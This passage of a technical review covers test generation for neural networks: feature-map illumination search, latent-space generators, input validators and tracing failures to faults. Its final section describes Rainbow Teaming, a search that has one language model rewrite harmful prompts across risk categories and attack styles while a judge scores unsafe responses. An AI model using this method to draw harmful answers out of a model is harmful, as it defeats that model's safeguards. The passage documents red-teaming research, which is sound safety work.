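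The same overlap affects the maps of failure probability. Zohdinasab and colleagues found a clear region of likely failures on the map of lateral position and steering variation, and another on the map of lateral position and tightest bend. They found none on the map of turns and tightest bend, and suggest that behavioural features may be better at describing the conditions that cause failures. The overlap is a simpler explanation. (Their text also describes cars that drive near the edge of the lane as having a lower mean lateral position, whereas by their own definition it should be higher, so readers of the driving maps should check which way the axis runs.)

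The map of turns and tightest bend gives a partial answer, because both of its features describe only the road. On this map, DeepHyperion found 143 failures, compared with 5.2 for DeepJanus, and significantly more failing cells. Its lead in the first study therefore didn't depend entirely on behavioural axes. Zohdinasab and colleagues write that the second study includes a pair of structural features, but each of the three driving pairs they list has at least one behavioural feature, so the second study can't be used to confirm this.

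The counts of failing cells in the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepHyperion averaged 53.4 failing cells on the map of lateral position and steering variation in the first study, while the plotted results for every tool in the second stay below 40. For the second study, the researchers retrained the driving network on different roads, and the axis ranges depended on a different set of tools.

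### Counting wrong answers instead of cells

Two test generators for image classifiers, published in June 2026, do not use the map. They measure variety by counting different wrong answers, so nobody has to choose features or write an input model.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) introduced LATTE, which uses an autoencoder to compress a seed image and an anchor, an image from another class, into two lists of numbers. It then moves the seed's numbers three tenths of the way towards the anchor's. For example, a seed of (2, 4) and an anchor of (12, −6) would give the new point (5, 1). LATTE replaces this point with the nearest codes that the autoencoder learned in training and turns the result back into an image.

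LATTE makes one image from each pair of seed and anchor, without going back to improve it. In the main experiment, it used 100 correctly classified seeds and 10,000 anchors for each. A failure was any image for which the network's answer differed from its answer for the seed. The other tools were SINVAD, the earlier latent-space generator, and Mimicry, which Weißl and colleagues built to find inputs on which two classes nearly tie:

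| Network | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE also produced more distinct wrong answers per seed than either SINVAD or Mimicry. It took about 8 seconds to make and run 10,000 digit images, compared with 39 seconds for Mimicry. LATTE found at least one failure for every seed, while SINVAD did for 29% to 44% of seeds. LATTE's images stayed closer to their seeds, as measured by a separate image network. The average distance on ImageNet was 0.066, compared with 0.093 for SINVAD and 0.114 for Mimicry.

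It is unclear whether the failure counts are totals for all 100 seeds or averages per seed. The LeNet-5 failure rate would be 0.3% if they are totals and 29% if they are averages. A later experiment with the same settings gives over 4,300 failures for LeNet-5 instead of 2,875, with no explanation for the difference.

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues counted an image as a failure if two networks disagreed about it. Out of 10,000 digit images, LATTE found 2,756 disagreements, compared with 718 for CIT4DNN and 264 for SINVAD. They measured variety by counting the different pairs of classes that the networks confused, up to a maximum of 45 for ten classes. LATTE still came first when they drew the same number of failures from each tool before counting the pairs, so that no tool could score well just because it had more failures.

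This correction would also be useful for feature maps. On the map of lateral position and steering variation, DeepJanus's roughly 5 failures occupied about 5 cells, while DeepHyperion's 183 occupied 53. Repeatedly drawing five of DeepHyperion's failures at random would show whether samples of that size were as varied as DeepJanus's five.

*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents the second tool, BayesWarp. It first finds the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer and changes only those. It then tries to push the image towards each rival class in turn, starting with the one in which the network has most confidence. Like the surrogate method of Gaier and colleagues, it predicts the effect of each possible change and favours changes whose predicted effect is either promising or uncertain.

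BayesWarp tries to maximise this objective:

objective = λ × T − (1 − λ) × O, where λ = T ÷ (T + O)

T is the network's confidence in the rival class and O is its confidence in the original answer. The weight λ, which the researchers describe as adaptively lowering O first and raising T later, cancels out when substituted, leaving (T² − O²) ÷ (T + O), which equals T − O. With T = 0.2 and O = 0.8, both expressions give −0.6. BayesWarp's objective is therefore almost the same as DeepHyperion's fitness for digits with the sign reversed, except that it targets one chosen rival at a time.

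The researchers compared BayesWarp with ADAPT, SUNTest and NSGen, three tools that use neuron activity to guide their changes. Each tool could make 10,000 changes to each of 100 seeds. For each network, this table compares the version of BayesWarp that did best on most networks with the other tool that found the most failures:

| Network | Best other tool | Its failures | Its neuron coverage | BayesWarp's failures | BayesWarp's neuron coverage |
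|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | SUNTest | 1,648 | 70.9% | 3,829 | 59.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | NSGen | 4,123 | 69.4% | 4,752 | 54.6% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | NSGen | 4,633 | 55.4% | 5,754 | 41.9% |

On every network, BayesWarp found more failures but had lower neuron coverage, which fits the earlier evidence that failures and coverage are only loosely related. The tools differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that lower coverage helps. BayesWarp scored higher on a criterion that counts only the neurons most important to a decision, but Duan and colleagues point out that this criterion partly favours their tool, because both use gradients to measure importance.

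The failures BayesWarp found covered five or six different wrong answers on digits and eight or nine on CIFAR-10, where nine is the maximum. On ImageNet, they covered 799 of the 1,000 classes for VGG19. The three other tools did worse in most cases, but each ran on only two of the three datasets, because some of their rules are tied to particular networks. The researchers therefore describe some of the comparisons as reference points rather than strict tests.

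To measure how much the guided search contributed, the researchers replaced it with random changes, and failures on VGG16 fell from 4,752 to 237.6. On all six networks, the number of failures with random changes is 5% of the number with the full tool, to the last printed digit. Six separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so this result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

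Neither the LATTE paper nor the BayesWarp paper compares its tool with the other or with DeepHyperion. Each of the two CIFAR-10 networks has the same accuracy in both papers, which allows a rough comparison. The reported failure count is higher for LATTE on VGG16 (5,513 vs. 4,752) and for BayesWarp on ResNet18 (5,265 vs. 4,802), so neither tool is clearly ahead.

Counting different wrong answers can also rank two tools in the opposite order from counting different features. Suppose each tool finds 50 images of the digit 5 that the network misreads. The first tool's images are all bold, and the network misreads them as 3s, 6s and 8s. The second tool's images cover every thickness and tilt, but the network misreads them all as 6s. The first tool finds more kinds of wrong answer, but the second would fill far more cells on a map. Wrong answers are easy to count for any classifier, including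 one for ImageNet, where nobody has found good hand-made features. But the count can't be used for a steering network, which has no classes, and it doesn't show a developer what the failing images have in common.

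## Checking that generated failures are valid

Counting failures only makes sense if each one is a mistake by the network. Most test generators don't check this, because they assume every changed image keeps the label of its seed.

### From a 5 to a 6

Suppose a search starts from an image of a 5 and gradually closes its lower curve. At first, the network and people both label the image a 5. Then the network classifies it as a 6 while people still see a 5, which is a real failure. A few steps later, people see a 6 too, so the network is right, but the tool still reports a failure because it still uses 5 as the correct label. The image is valid, because a person can confidently label it as a digit, but it hasn't preserved its original label. If the search continues until the strokes are tangled, the image becomes invalid, and nobody can say which label is correct.

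A failure can also be misleading when people can recognise what an image shows but the system would never receive such an image. Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism, since an edited picture of a dog may still be recognisable as an animal but look extremely unrealistic. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that looks for anomalies in pictures of power-grid equipment and edits photographs taken in South Korea to imitate Canadian snow. One edited picture had snowflakes in places that made no sense, and another showed a white-out in which even an expert couldn't have spotted an anomaly.

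Ordinary programs can reject bad inputs. For example, a square root function can raise an error for a negative number. An image classifier, however, accepts any image of the right size, so one trained only on animals labels a car as an animal.

### How the image was made

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Small changes usually leave a digit readable, but they can add up if a tool limits only the size of each one. DeepXplore's lighting rule turned some digits almost completely white or black.

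Other tools move through the latent space of a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder or a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generated images resemble the training data, but a small step in the latent space can turn a 5 into a convincing 6. Some points also produce images that mean nothing to a person.

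DeepJanus and DeepHyperion generate inputs by editing a domain model, such as the outline of a digit. An edited digit is still a pen stroke, so it is less likely to be nonsense. The main risk is that the domain model leaves out part of what real inputs look like.

### Automated validators

Checking images by hand is slow, so researchers have built validators that try to do it automatically. The two best-known validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. An autoencoder trained on digits, for example, rebuilds digits well and other things badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the original is invalid.

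Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced the method behind DAIV. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel, which together give the probability of rebuilding the original image. To set a threshold, the tester also needs an anomaly set of images that clearly don't belong, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. DAIV tries many thresholds on the digits and clothes and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

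F-measure = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted images that are digits, and recall is the share of digits that are accepted. A threshold that accepts 95 of 100 digits and 5 of 100 pictures of clothes has an F-measure of 0.95. One that accepts 99 of the digits and 30 of the clothing pictures has an F-measure of 0.86, so DAIV would use the first threshold.

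SelfOracle needs no anomaly set. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a way to warn a self-driving car when its surroundings look unfamiliar. SelfOracle measures the average squared difference between each training image and its reconstruction, then fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these errors. The tester chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, and the threshold is the error that this share of the distribution exceeds. In the paper's example, the distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065.

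DAIV's threshold is set to separate digits from clothes, so it may accept a ruined digit, which still looks much more like a digit than a shoe does. SelfOracle's threshold limits how many normal images it rejects but doesn't limit how many invalid ones it accepts. Neither method checks whether an image still matches its original label, so a 5 that has been changed into a perfect 6 would pass both.

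Dola and colleagues ran their validator on tests generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, and judged 42% of them invalid on average. Invalid tests can also inflate coverage. On LeNet-1, 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%, though another 100 valid images might have raised it too.

The validator's results depended heavily on its generative model. The autoencoder rejected at most 46% of DLFuzz's digits for any of the four networks, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them.

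### What people thought of the same images

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement. They tested five generators on MNIST digits, house numbers from the SVHN collection of street photographs, and ImageNet photographs. Two of the generators, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, work in latent space. Each generator produced 100 failures for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which couldn't run on ImageNet because it had no suitable domain model. The generators always started from images of a 5 for the digit tasks and images of a pizza for ImageNet.

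The 220 assessors came from a crowdsourcing site. Two people judged each image, choosing a class or saying that it didn't belong to the domain. The researchers dropped images on which the two disagreed about validity, so the last two columns cover only the rest:

| Task and generator | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People judged valid | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
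| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST, SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
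| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable images. SINVAD's house numbers looked real to people, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. So at most about six of its 100 reported failures were confirmed mistakes by the network. DeepJanus did well on MNIST, which is encouraging for DeepHyperion because both tools edit digits in the same way.

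On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but people judged about 90% of the images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often than DAIV or SelfOracle did.

Both validators look worse in the detailed counts. People agreed that 95 images were invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle 29, all of them house numbers. DAIV also rejected 216 images that people considered valid, and SelfOracle rejected 107.

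The autoencoders were reacting to features that people ignore. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so the autoencoders treated a digit with faint noise behind it as unlike the training data. DeepJanus drew house numbers as black-and-white outlines, unlike anything in the training photographs, although people could still read most of them. On ImageNet, the autoencoders had been trained on such varied textures that they could reconstruct almost anything, including SINVAD images that people saw as meaningless patches.

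As with DeepHyperion's maps, the results might differ for digits other than 5. The figures for house numbers also leave out the hardest images, the roughly one quarter on which the assessors disagreed.

### Choosing a generative model

Newer generative models make better photographs, but this doesn't always make them better sources of tests. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used one search algorithm with autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models. They generated 100 seeds with each model for each task, and 364 people judged the failures, two per image. The table gives the results for the larger of two mutation sizes. Each cell contains the share of failures that both people considered valid, the share of those that kept their label, and the number of images that passed both checks:

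| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74%, 49%, 36 images | 70%, 63%, 42 images | 40%, 34%, 12 images |
| SVHN | 39%, 31%, 8 images | 36%, 50%, 15 images | 23%, 18%, 4 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 31%, 33%, 4 images | 32%, 23%, 5 images | 62%, 69%, 37 images |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 100%, 64%, 9 images | 84%, 32%, 23 images | 94%, 56%, 46 images |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 80%, 75%, 15 images | 87%, 51%, 44 images | 100%, 86%, 63 images |

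The diffusion model was the worst choice for digits and the best for photographs. It was also slow, taking almost a second to make a digit that the autoencoder could make in 0.27 milliseconds. The autoencoder's high percentages on ImageNet are less useful than they look, because the network recognised only 14 of its teddy bear seeds and 25 of its pizzas. (The paper's text gives the diffusion model a 32-fold lead over the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts of 37 and 5 make it about sevenfold.)

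These validity rates aren't directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's because Maryam and colleagues kept images in the total when the two assessors disagreed, which lowers the percentages.

The way a tool steers the generative model also affects whether its images are valid. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduced HyNeA, which attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts that network separately for each image to push the tested network towards a wrong answer while keeping the picture close to the original. On ImageNet, people judged that 79% of HyNeA's images kept their label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool, and 29% for the GAN-based Mimicry. HyNeA's images also scored 0.75 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others scored 0.44 and 0.39.

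HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is convincing, but GIFTbench could produce only two of the ten classes, so its scores come from four images. The 20 assessors also agreed only moderately. They were asked whether a named object was present, which may have prompted some to see it. Asking what the picture showed would have been a stricter test.

A tester can make a GAN's images more recognisable by pulling them towards the average. For each latent code w, this method, called truncation, uses:

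new code = average code + ψ × (w − average code)

Truncation moves an image's latent code toward the average code, keeping a fraction ψ of the distance between them. With an average of 2, a code of 7 and ψ = 0.6, the new code is 5. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) reports that using ψ = 0.6 with Mimicry raised the number of valid MNIST images from 11 to 20 out of 25, and of valid CIFAR-10 images from 13 to 17. But the average visual difference between images fell by 22% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Truncation makes images valid by making them more typical, so it could remove the unusual cases a tester most wants to find.

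### A procedure for checking failures

Testers should sample from everything the generator reported as a failure, before any filtering. A random sample of 100 images per generator and task is a reasonable start. If 80 are valid, the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 87%. With only 20 images, the same rate gives an interval from 58% to 92%. Testers can also mix in some real images from the test set to see how often people misread those.

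The failing cells in a feature map need a separate validity check. An image of a 5 that has turned into a clear 6 may have a very low fitness, because the network classifies it as a 6 with high confidence, so it can replace a real failure in the same cell. DeepHyperion-CS reduces this problem by treating all fitness values below −0.1 as equal, but an image whose label has changed can still fill the cell first. Testers should save every failure the search generates, so they can look for a real one if people reject the image on the map.

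Three people should independently label each image with a class, "none of these" or "unsure", without seeing the seed's label or the network's answer. A third judge usually settles a disagreement between the other two. The evaluation in *DiffGAN* (2024) used three people, but left out ImageNet because checking more images would have taken too much work. Experts should judge specialised images, such as those of power-grid equipment. Someone who knows where the system will run should also say whether each image could occur there.

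When there are too many images for people to check, an automated validator can check some of them. Ghobari and colleagues' tool, HiL-TV, compares each changed image with its original using 13 similarity measures. A classifier, trained on examples that people have already labelled, accepts or rejects the pairs it can classify with high confidence. People label some of the remaining pairs, the classifier is retrained, and the process repeats until no pairs are left. HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy on two datasets, but people had labelled between a quarter and three quarters of the images before the tool started.

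Reports should give the number of failures before and after each check, and count disagreements separately. If the tester uses a validator, people should also judge a sample of what it rejected. Suppose a generator reports 1,000 images as failures, and a validator accepts 700 and rejects 300. People judge 100 from each group and find 80 real failures in the accepted sample and 40 in the rejected sample. That suggests 560 + 120 = 680 real failures. Filtering would raise the share of real failures from about 68% to 80%, but would discard about 120 real failures.

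Those 120 may be the most useful, because a validator may reject a rare image, such as a barred 7, for the same reason that the classifier misclassifies it. It's safer to use the validator's score to decide which images people check first, and to delete an image only after people have rejected it. Some rejected images still suggest other tests worth running. For example, nobody could find an anomaly in the white-out picture, but white-outs happen in Canada, so the company could test whether its system reports a loss of visibility.

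## Tracing failures to faults and repairing them

A valid failure shows that a network is wrong about one input. To repair the network, a developer has to find the fault that caused the failure.

Suppose a feature map shows a cluster of failures among barred 7s, and the developer suspects that the training set has too few of them. To confirm that this is the fault, they would need to show that:

- the failures have a common cause and don't just look alike;
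- the cause is something they can name and act on;
- removing it stops the failures, even on barred 7s that they didn't use for the repair, without causing new failures elsewhere;
- the failures also happen outside the test setup, for example on real handwriting.

### Explaining individual failures

Zohdinasab compared feature maps with two standard methods for explaining a network's answer. Integrated gradients scores how much each pixel or word contributed to the answer by adding up the network's gradients as the input changes in small steps from a blank one to the real one. LIME hides random parts of the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to estimate each part's contribution. Both produce a heatmap of the input, whereas a feature map describes the input as a whole, for example as bold and tilted to the left.

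She applied the methods to 250 misread 5s and to 250 positive film reviews that a network had classified as negative. For the reviews, the features were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. She grouped inputs with similar heatmaps, then checked whether the inputs in each group also shared a cell on the map:

agreement for one group = Σ p²

Here p is the share of the group's inputs that fall in a given cell, and the sum runs over all cells. If 77 of 100 inputs are in one cell and the other 23 in another, the agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65. She averaged this over all groups, repeated the calculation with the roles of groups and cells swapped, and kept the higher result. The average was 0.65 for integrated gradients and 0.64 for LIME, so the maps and the heatmaps sort failures differently.

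These averages are hard to interpret, because agreement is high whenever most inputs share a cell. Maps that grouped digits by rotation alone scored between 0.82 and 0.94 against every type of heatmap. If 95% of the digits were in one of the five rotation cells, even random groups would score about 0.9. Also, 204 of the 250 digits came from SINVAD, and Riccio and Tonella found that only 58% of its valid digits kept their label. Many of the 5s counted as misclassified may therefore have been other digits that the network classified correctly.

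Zohdinasab also asked software engineering researchers to judge explanations for ten misread MNIST digits and ten misclassified reviews. They could choose every explanation that seemed plausible, or none:

| Explanation | Digits (290 answers) | Reviews (190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None of them | 37% | 13% |

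For digits, the feature values did about as well as the heatmaps, and in about half of the answers that chose them, the assessor chose nothing else. But feature values can only describe what the map measures. For one 5, the integrated gradients heatmap highlighted the pixels that made its top look like a 9. Of the 29 assessors, 23 chose this heatmap and only five chose the feature values, since boldness, rotation and discontinuity can't describe a nearly closed loop.

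The study may underrate feature maps because the assessors saw only the feature values of a single image, without a map showing that similar images also failed. It also measured only whether people found an explanation plausible, and the network may have reacted to something quite different.

### Association and cause

A high failure rate in a cell of the map shows that failures are associated with that cell's feature values. But something else may cause them, such as a feature the map leaves out or an odd hook that many of the cell's inputs inherited from one parent.

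A developer can test a suspected cause by changing only that feature. To test thinness, they could take 50 thin 5s that the network misreads, thicken the strokes without altering the shape or tilt, and count how many it now reads correctly. They could then thin the strokes of 50 bold 5s that it reads correctly. If the failures disappear in the first group and appear in the second, thinness is a cause. DeepHyperion's editable digits would make this fairly easy, and the tool Detect already makes similar single-feature changes to photographs.

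Even then, the developer would know only which property of the input causes the failures. The fault could be a shortage of thin digits in the training set, or a preprocessing step that erases thin strokes.

### Gaps in the training data

A feature map can help to find missing training data, because developers can place the training inputs on the same map as the tests. Zohdinasab and colleagues did this with DeepHyperion-CS. They counted failing cells that contained no training data separately from failing cells where the network had handled all the training data correctly:

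| Map | Failing cells with no training data | Failing cells with correctly handled training data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, boldness and discontinuity | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Digits, boldness and rotation | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Digits, rotation and discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |
| Driving, lateral position and steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Driving, lateral position and turns | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Driving, steering variation and curvature | 12.1 | 0.0 |

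Failures in cells with no training data could well come from a gap in the data. For failures in the other cells, the training data included inputs with similar feature values that the network handled correctly, so a gap explains these failures less fully. They may depend on a feature that the map doesn't include, or the cell may contain too few training inputs.

Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that failures are harder to find in cells that already contain training data. But the table gives only the number of failing cells, not the share of cells that failed. If 20 of 25 cells with training data failed, and 100 of 400 cells without it failed, the cells with training data would have fewer failures but a much higher failure rate (80% versus 25%).

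Their most striking result is that the search filled up to 200% more cells than the training data did on the map of steering variation and curvature. However, the training images came from drives on only 20 roads. If each road counts as one input, the training data could fill at most 20 cells, so the search filled at most 40 more.

Steering variation also depends on the driver. The simulator's autopilot drove the training roads and presumably steered smoothly, so a run in which the network swerves out of its lane could fall in a new cell even on one of those roads. This might explain why none of the new failing cells on this map already contained training data.

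These new inputs might make good training data, but the experiment only counted cells and didn't retrain the networks.

### Aiming the search at one cell

Developers may want many failures of one kind because they are investigating a suspicious cell or because a deployed system has started to receive inputs that were rare during development. Zohdinasab's tool DeepAtash searches for failures in a cell the tester chooses.

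Like DeepHyperion, DeepAtash changes existing inputs, but it favours those that are near the target cell, close to failing and different from the ones it has already saved. It saves inputs that land in the target cell or next to it. Once its archive is full, a new input replaces the worst saved one if it is nearer to the target. If the two are equally near, DeepAtash keeps the one closer to failing, or, if they still tie, the one that differs more from the other saved inputs.

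In one-hour searches, DeepAtash found an average of 16 failures inside the target cell for digits and 19.5 for film reviews, compared with 1.4 and 1.7 for DeepHyperion-CS. A large gap is unsurprising because DeepHyperion-CS searches the whole map. More interestingly, DeepAtash found failures in all six target cells that DeepHyperion-CS had left empty, so those combinations of features are possible.

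### Retraining on the failures

To see if these failures could help repair a network, Zohdinasab added half of them to the original training data and trained the network further. She then tested it on the other half and on the original test set:

| Task | Held-out failures, before | Held-out failures, after | Original test set, before | Original test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0% | 99.0% to 99.9% | 99.11% | 99.23% to 99.24% |
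| Reviews | 0% | 97.4% to 99.5% | 88.19% | 89.56% to 89.58% |

The repair worked on failures the network had not trained on, and overall accuracy rose slightly. This result is the most direct evidence that illumination search can help developers fix failures, but the experiment was too easy in several ways.

Both halves came from the same searches, so a held-out digit may be nearly identical to one in the training half. Putting all the descendants of a seed in the same half would have been a stricter test. The generated digits were all 5s, and the reviews were all positive. A network that learned to answer "5" for every digit with the target features would have scored 100% on the held-out half. The original test set would reveal this only if it contained enough digits other than 5 with those features. Generating 3s and 6s in the same cell would be a better check.

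The small rise in overall accuracy is also doubtful, because DeepAtash took its seeds from the test sets. The generated digits had to stay close to those seeds, so the retraining data included slightly altered test images with the right labels. Similarly, DeepAtash changed reviews by replacing words with synonyms, adding a synonym after an adjective or repeating sentences, which leaves most of the original text intact. On MNIST, the rise from 99.11% to 99.23% amounts to 12 of the 10,000 test images.

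The experiment also needed a comparison with a network that received the same amount of extra training on other inputs. Pei and colleagues made this comparison for DeepXplore and report that retraining on its inputs gave up to 3% higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs. Comparing the effect of retraining across cells would also be useful. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that retraining on one group of similar failures fixed that group much more than others. If the same were true of cells, they would be more likely to represent separate causes.

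### Repairing a driving network

DeepAtash needs too many simulations to work well on driving. In ten-hour searches, it found no failures in or next to any of the three target cells Zohdinasab tried. A second version, DeepAtash-LR, uses linear regression to predict how the car will behave, and simulates a road only if the prediction puts that road in or near the target cell. DeepAtash-LR found failures near all three cells.

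Zohdinasab then retrained the driving network on 80% of the failing roads and tested it on the rest. It had failed on all the held-out roads before retraining, but now completed 57% to 75% of them, depending on the pair of features. On ten random roads that it had always completed before, its success rate was 93% to 100%. She found no statistically significant drop, but a test on ten roads could easily miss a small drop.

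On the random roads, the average squared error of the steering angle halved after retraining for every pair of features, even where the car completed fewer roads. Retraining can therefore make a network's predictions on individual images more accurate while making the car's driving slightly worse.

### Failures in a second simulator

A simulated car might leave its lane because of a quirk in the simulator. Companies can reduce this risk with a digital twin, a detailed software replica of a particular vehicle, but building one can take up to five years. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two cheaper general-purpose simulators could predict failures on a digital twin.

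They used BeamNG, which models the car as masses joined by springs so that it can bend, and Udacity, which models it as rigid. The digital twin simulated the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale self-driving model car.

The researchers ran DeepHyperion in each simulator to fill maps of curvature and number of turns. They then drove each road in the other simulator as well, so that both maps contained the same roads. To combine the maps, they multiplied the two failure rates in each cell:

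combined score = failure rate in BeamNG × failure rate in Udacity

In one cell, a network failed on every road in both simulators, so the score, which is the product of the two failure rates, was 1. It failed on half of those roads in the digital twin. In another cell, it failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the score was 0, and it didn't fail in the twin either. Multiplying the rates removes failures that only one simulator reproduces, some of which may be real. A developer more worried about missing failures should also look at cells where the simulators disagree.

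Biagiola and colleagues tested three networks, each trained once on plain simulator images and once on images that another network had made to look like camera pictures. They measured how well the maps ranked the twin's failing cells above its other cells. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2:

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
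| Dave-2, plain | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Dave-2, realistic | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, realistic | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, realistic | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The combined map was best in four of the six cases, but its average score was only 0.60, compared with 0.58 for BeamNG alone and 0.50 for Udacity alone. Using both simulators mainly protects a developer who doesn't know which one is more reliable.

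Even a single simulator's map predicted the twin's failures much better than chance, which is the more important result for a tester using feature maps. The correlation between the combined score and the twin's failure rate was between 0.42 and 0.71. Many of the failing regions that DeepHyperion found are therefore not specific to one simulator. The predictions were weaker with realistic images, which matter more for a physical car.

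Biagiola and colleagues didn't drive these roads with the physical model car. They cite an earlier study in which networks steered similarly in the twin and in the real car, but cars that steer similarly overall could still fail on different roads.

### Planted faults

Retraining can remove failures without revealing the original fault. If a badly chosen learning rate made a network weak on thin digits, adding more thin digits might hide the problem. In most experiments, researchers can't check whether a map led to the right fault, because they don't know what the fault was.

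They can get around this by planting a fault. DeepCrime, the tool Kim and colleagues used in their dispute over NLC, creates mutants with faults like those developers report, including types from the catalogue by Humbatova and colleagues. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), the catalogue contains 92 types of fault. They fall into five main groups: faults in the model, in tensors and inputs, in training, in the use of graphics processors and in calls to software libraries. For each of 13 of the 15 categories in Humbatova and colleagues' survey, at least half of the developers had come across such faults.

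Training is partly random, so two networks can behave differently even if neither has a planted fault. DeepCrime therefore trains the original network and the mutant several times each and uses a statistical test to compare their results on the test suite. The suite kills the mutant only if the results differ by more than chance would explain.

A related tool, DeepMetis, searches for inputs that the original network handles correctly and the mutants don't. Zohdinasab and colleagues describe both tools, but in their own experiments they count failures and feature-map cells and don't use planted faults. The experiments on DeepAtash and the two driving simulators don't use planted faults either, so none of this work shows how often a feature map leads a developer to the right fault.

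Mutants would make it easy to measure how well the map from an illumination search helps developers trace failures to faults. A researcher could remove most of the thin 5s from a training set, train a mutant on the rest and run the same search on the mutant and the original. If the map is useful, it should show many more failures among thin 5s for the mutant than for the original, and about the same number elsewhere. A developer who sees only the mutant's map could then try to guess what the researcher removed.

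The method would probably work better for missing data than for bad settings. A learning rate that is far too high could cause failures across the whole map, with no pattern to suggest their source. Real faults can also be more complicated than planted ones. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* classified the repairs to faulty programs and allowed for several fault types in one repair, such as a change to both the last layer's activation function and the loss function, which measures the network's error during training. A map that can trace single planted faults might not be able to separate two faults that affect the same inputs.

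## Applying illumination search to language models and agents

DeepHyperion can place a digit on its map by counting bright pixels, but no such formula exists for the content or style of a prompt. Testers have therefore changed three parts of illumination search to apply it to language models. The axes are usually categories, such as the kind of harm a prompt could lead to and the style of the request. A second language model mutates prompts by rewriting them, and a third, the judge, acts as the oracle.

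Most of this work is red teaming, in which developers attack their own system to find its weaknesses. A failure is usually a harmful response the model should have refused to give.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built the first well-known version. Their map has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play, which makes 100 cells with one prompt each. One round of the search works like this:

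1. Pick a prompt from the map at random as the parent.
2. Pick a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
3. Ask the mutator, a Llama 2 70B model, to rewrite the parent for the new risk category and then for the new style.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the target model.
6. Ask the judge, also Llama 2 70B, whether this response is more unsafe than the response to the cell's current prompt. The winning prompt keeps the cell.

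For the second step, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gives each cell the probability F that its current response is unsafe. The search should then pick cells with a probability proportional to e^(−F/t), where t is a setting. With t = 0.5, a cell at 0.2 is about four times as likely to be picked as a cell at 0.9. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign and would favour the cells that already work best, which contradicts the text.)

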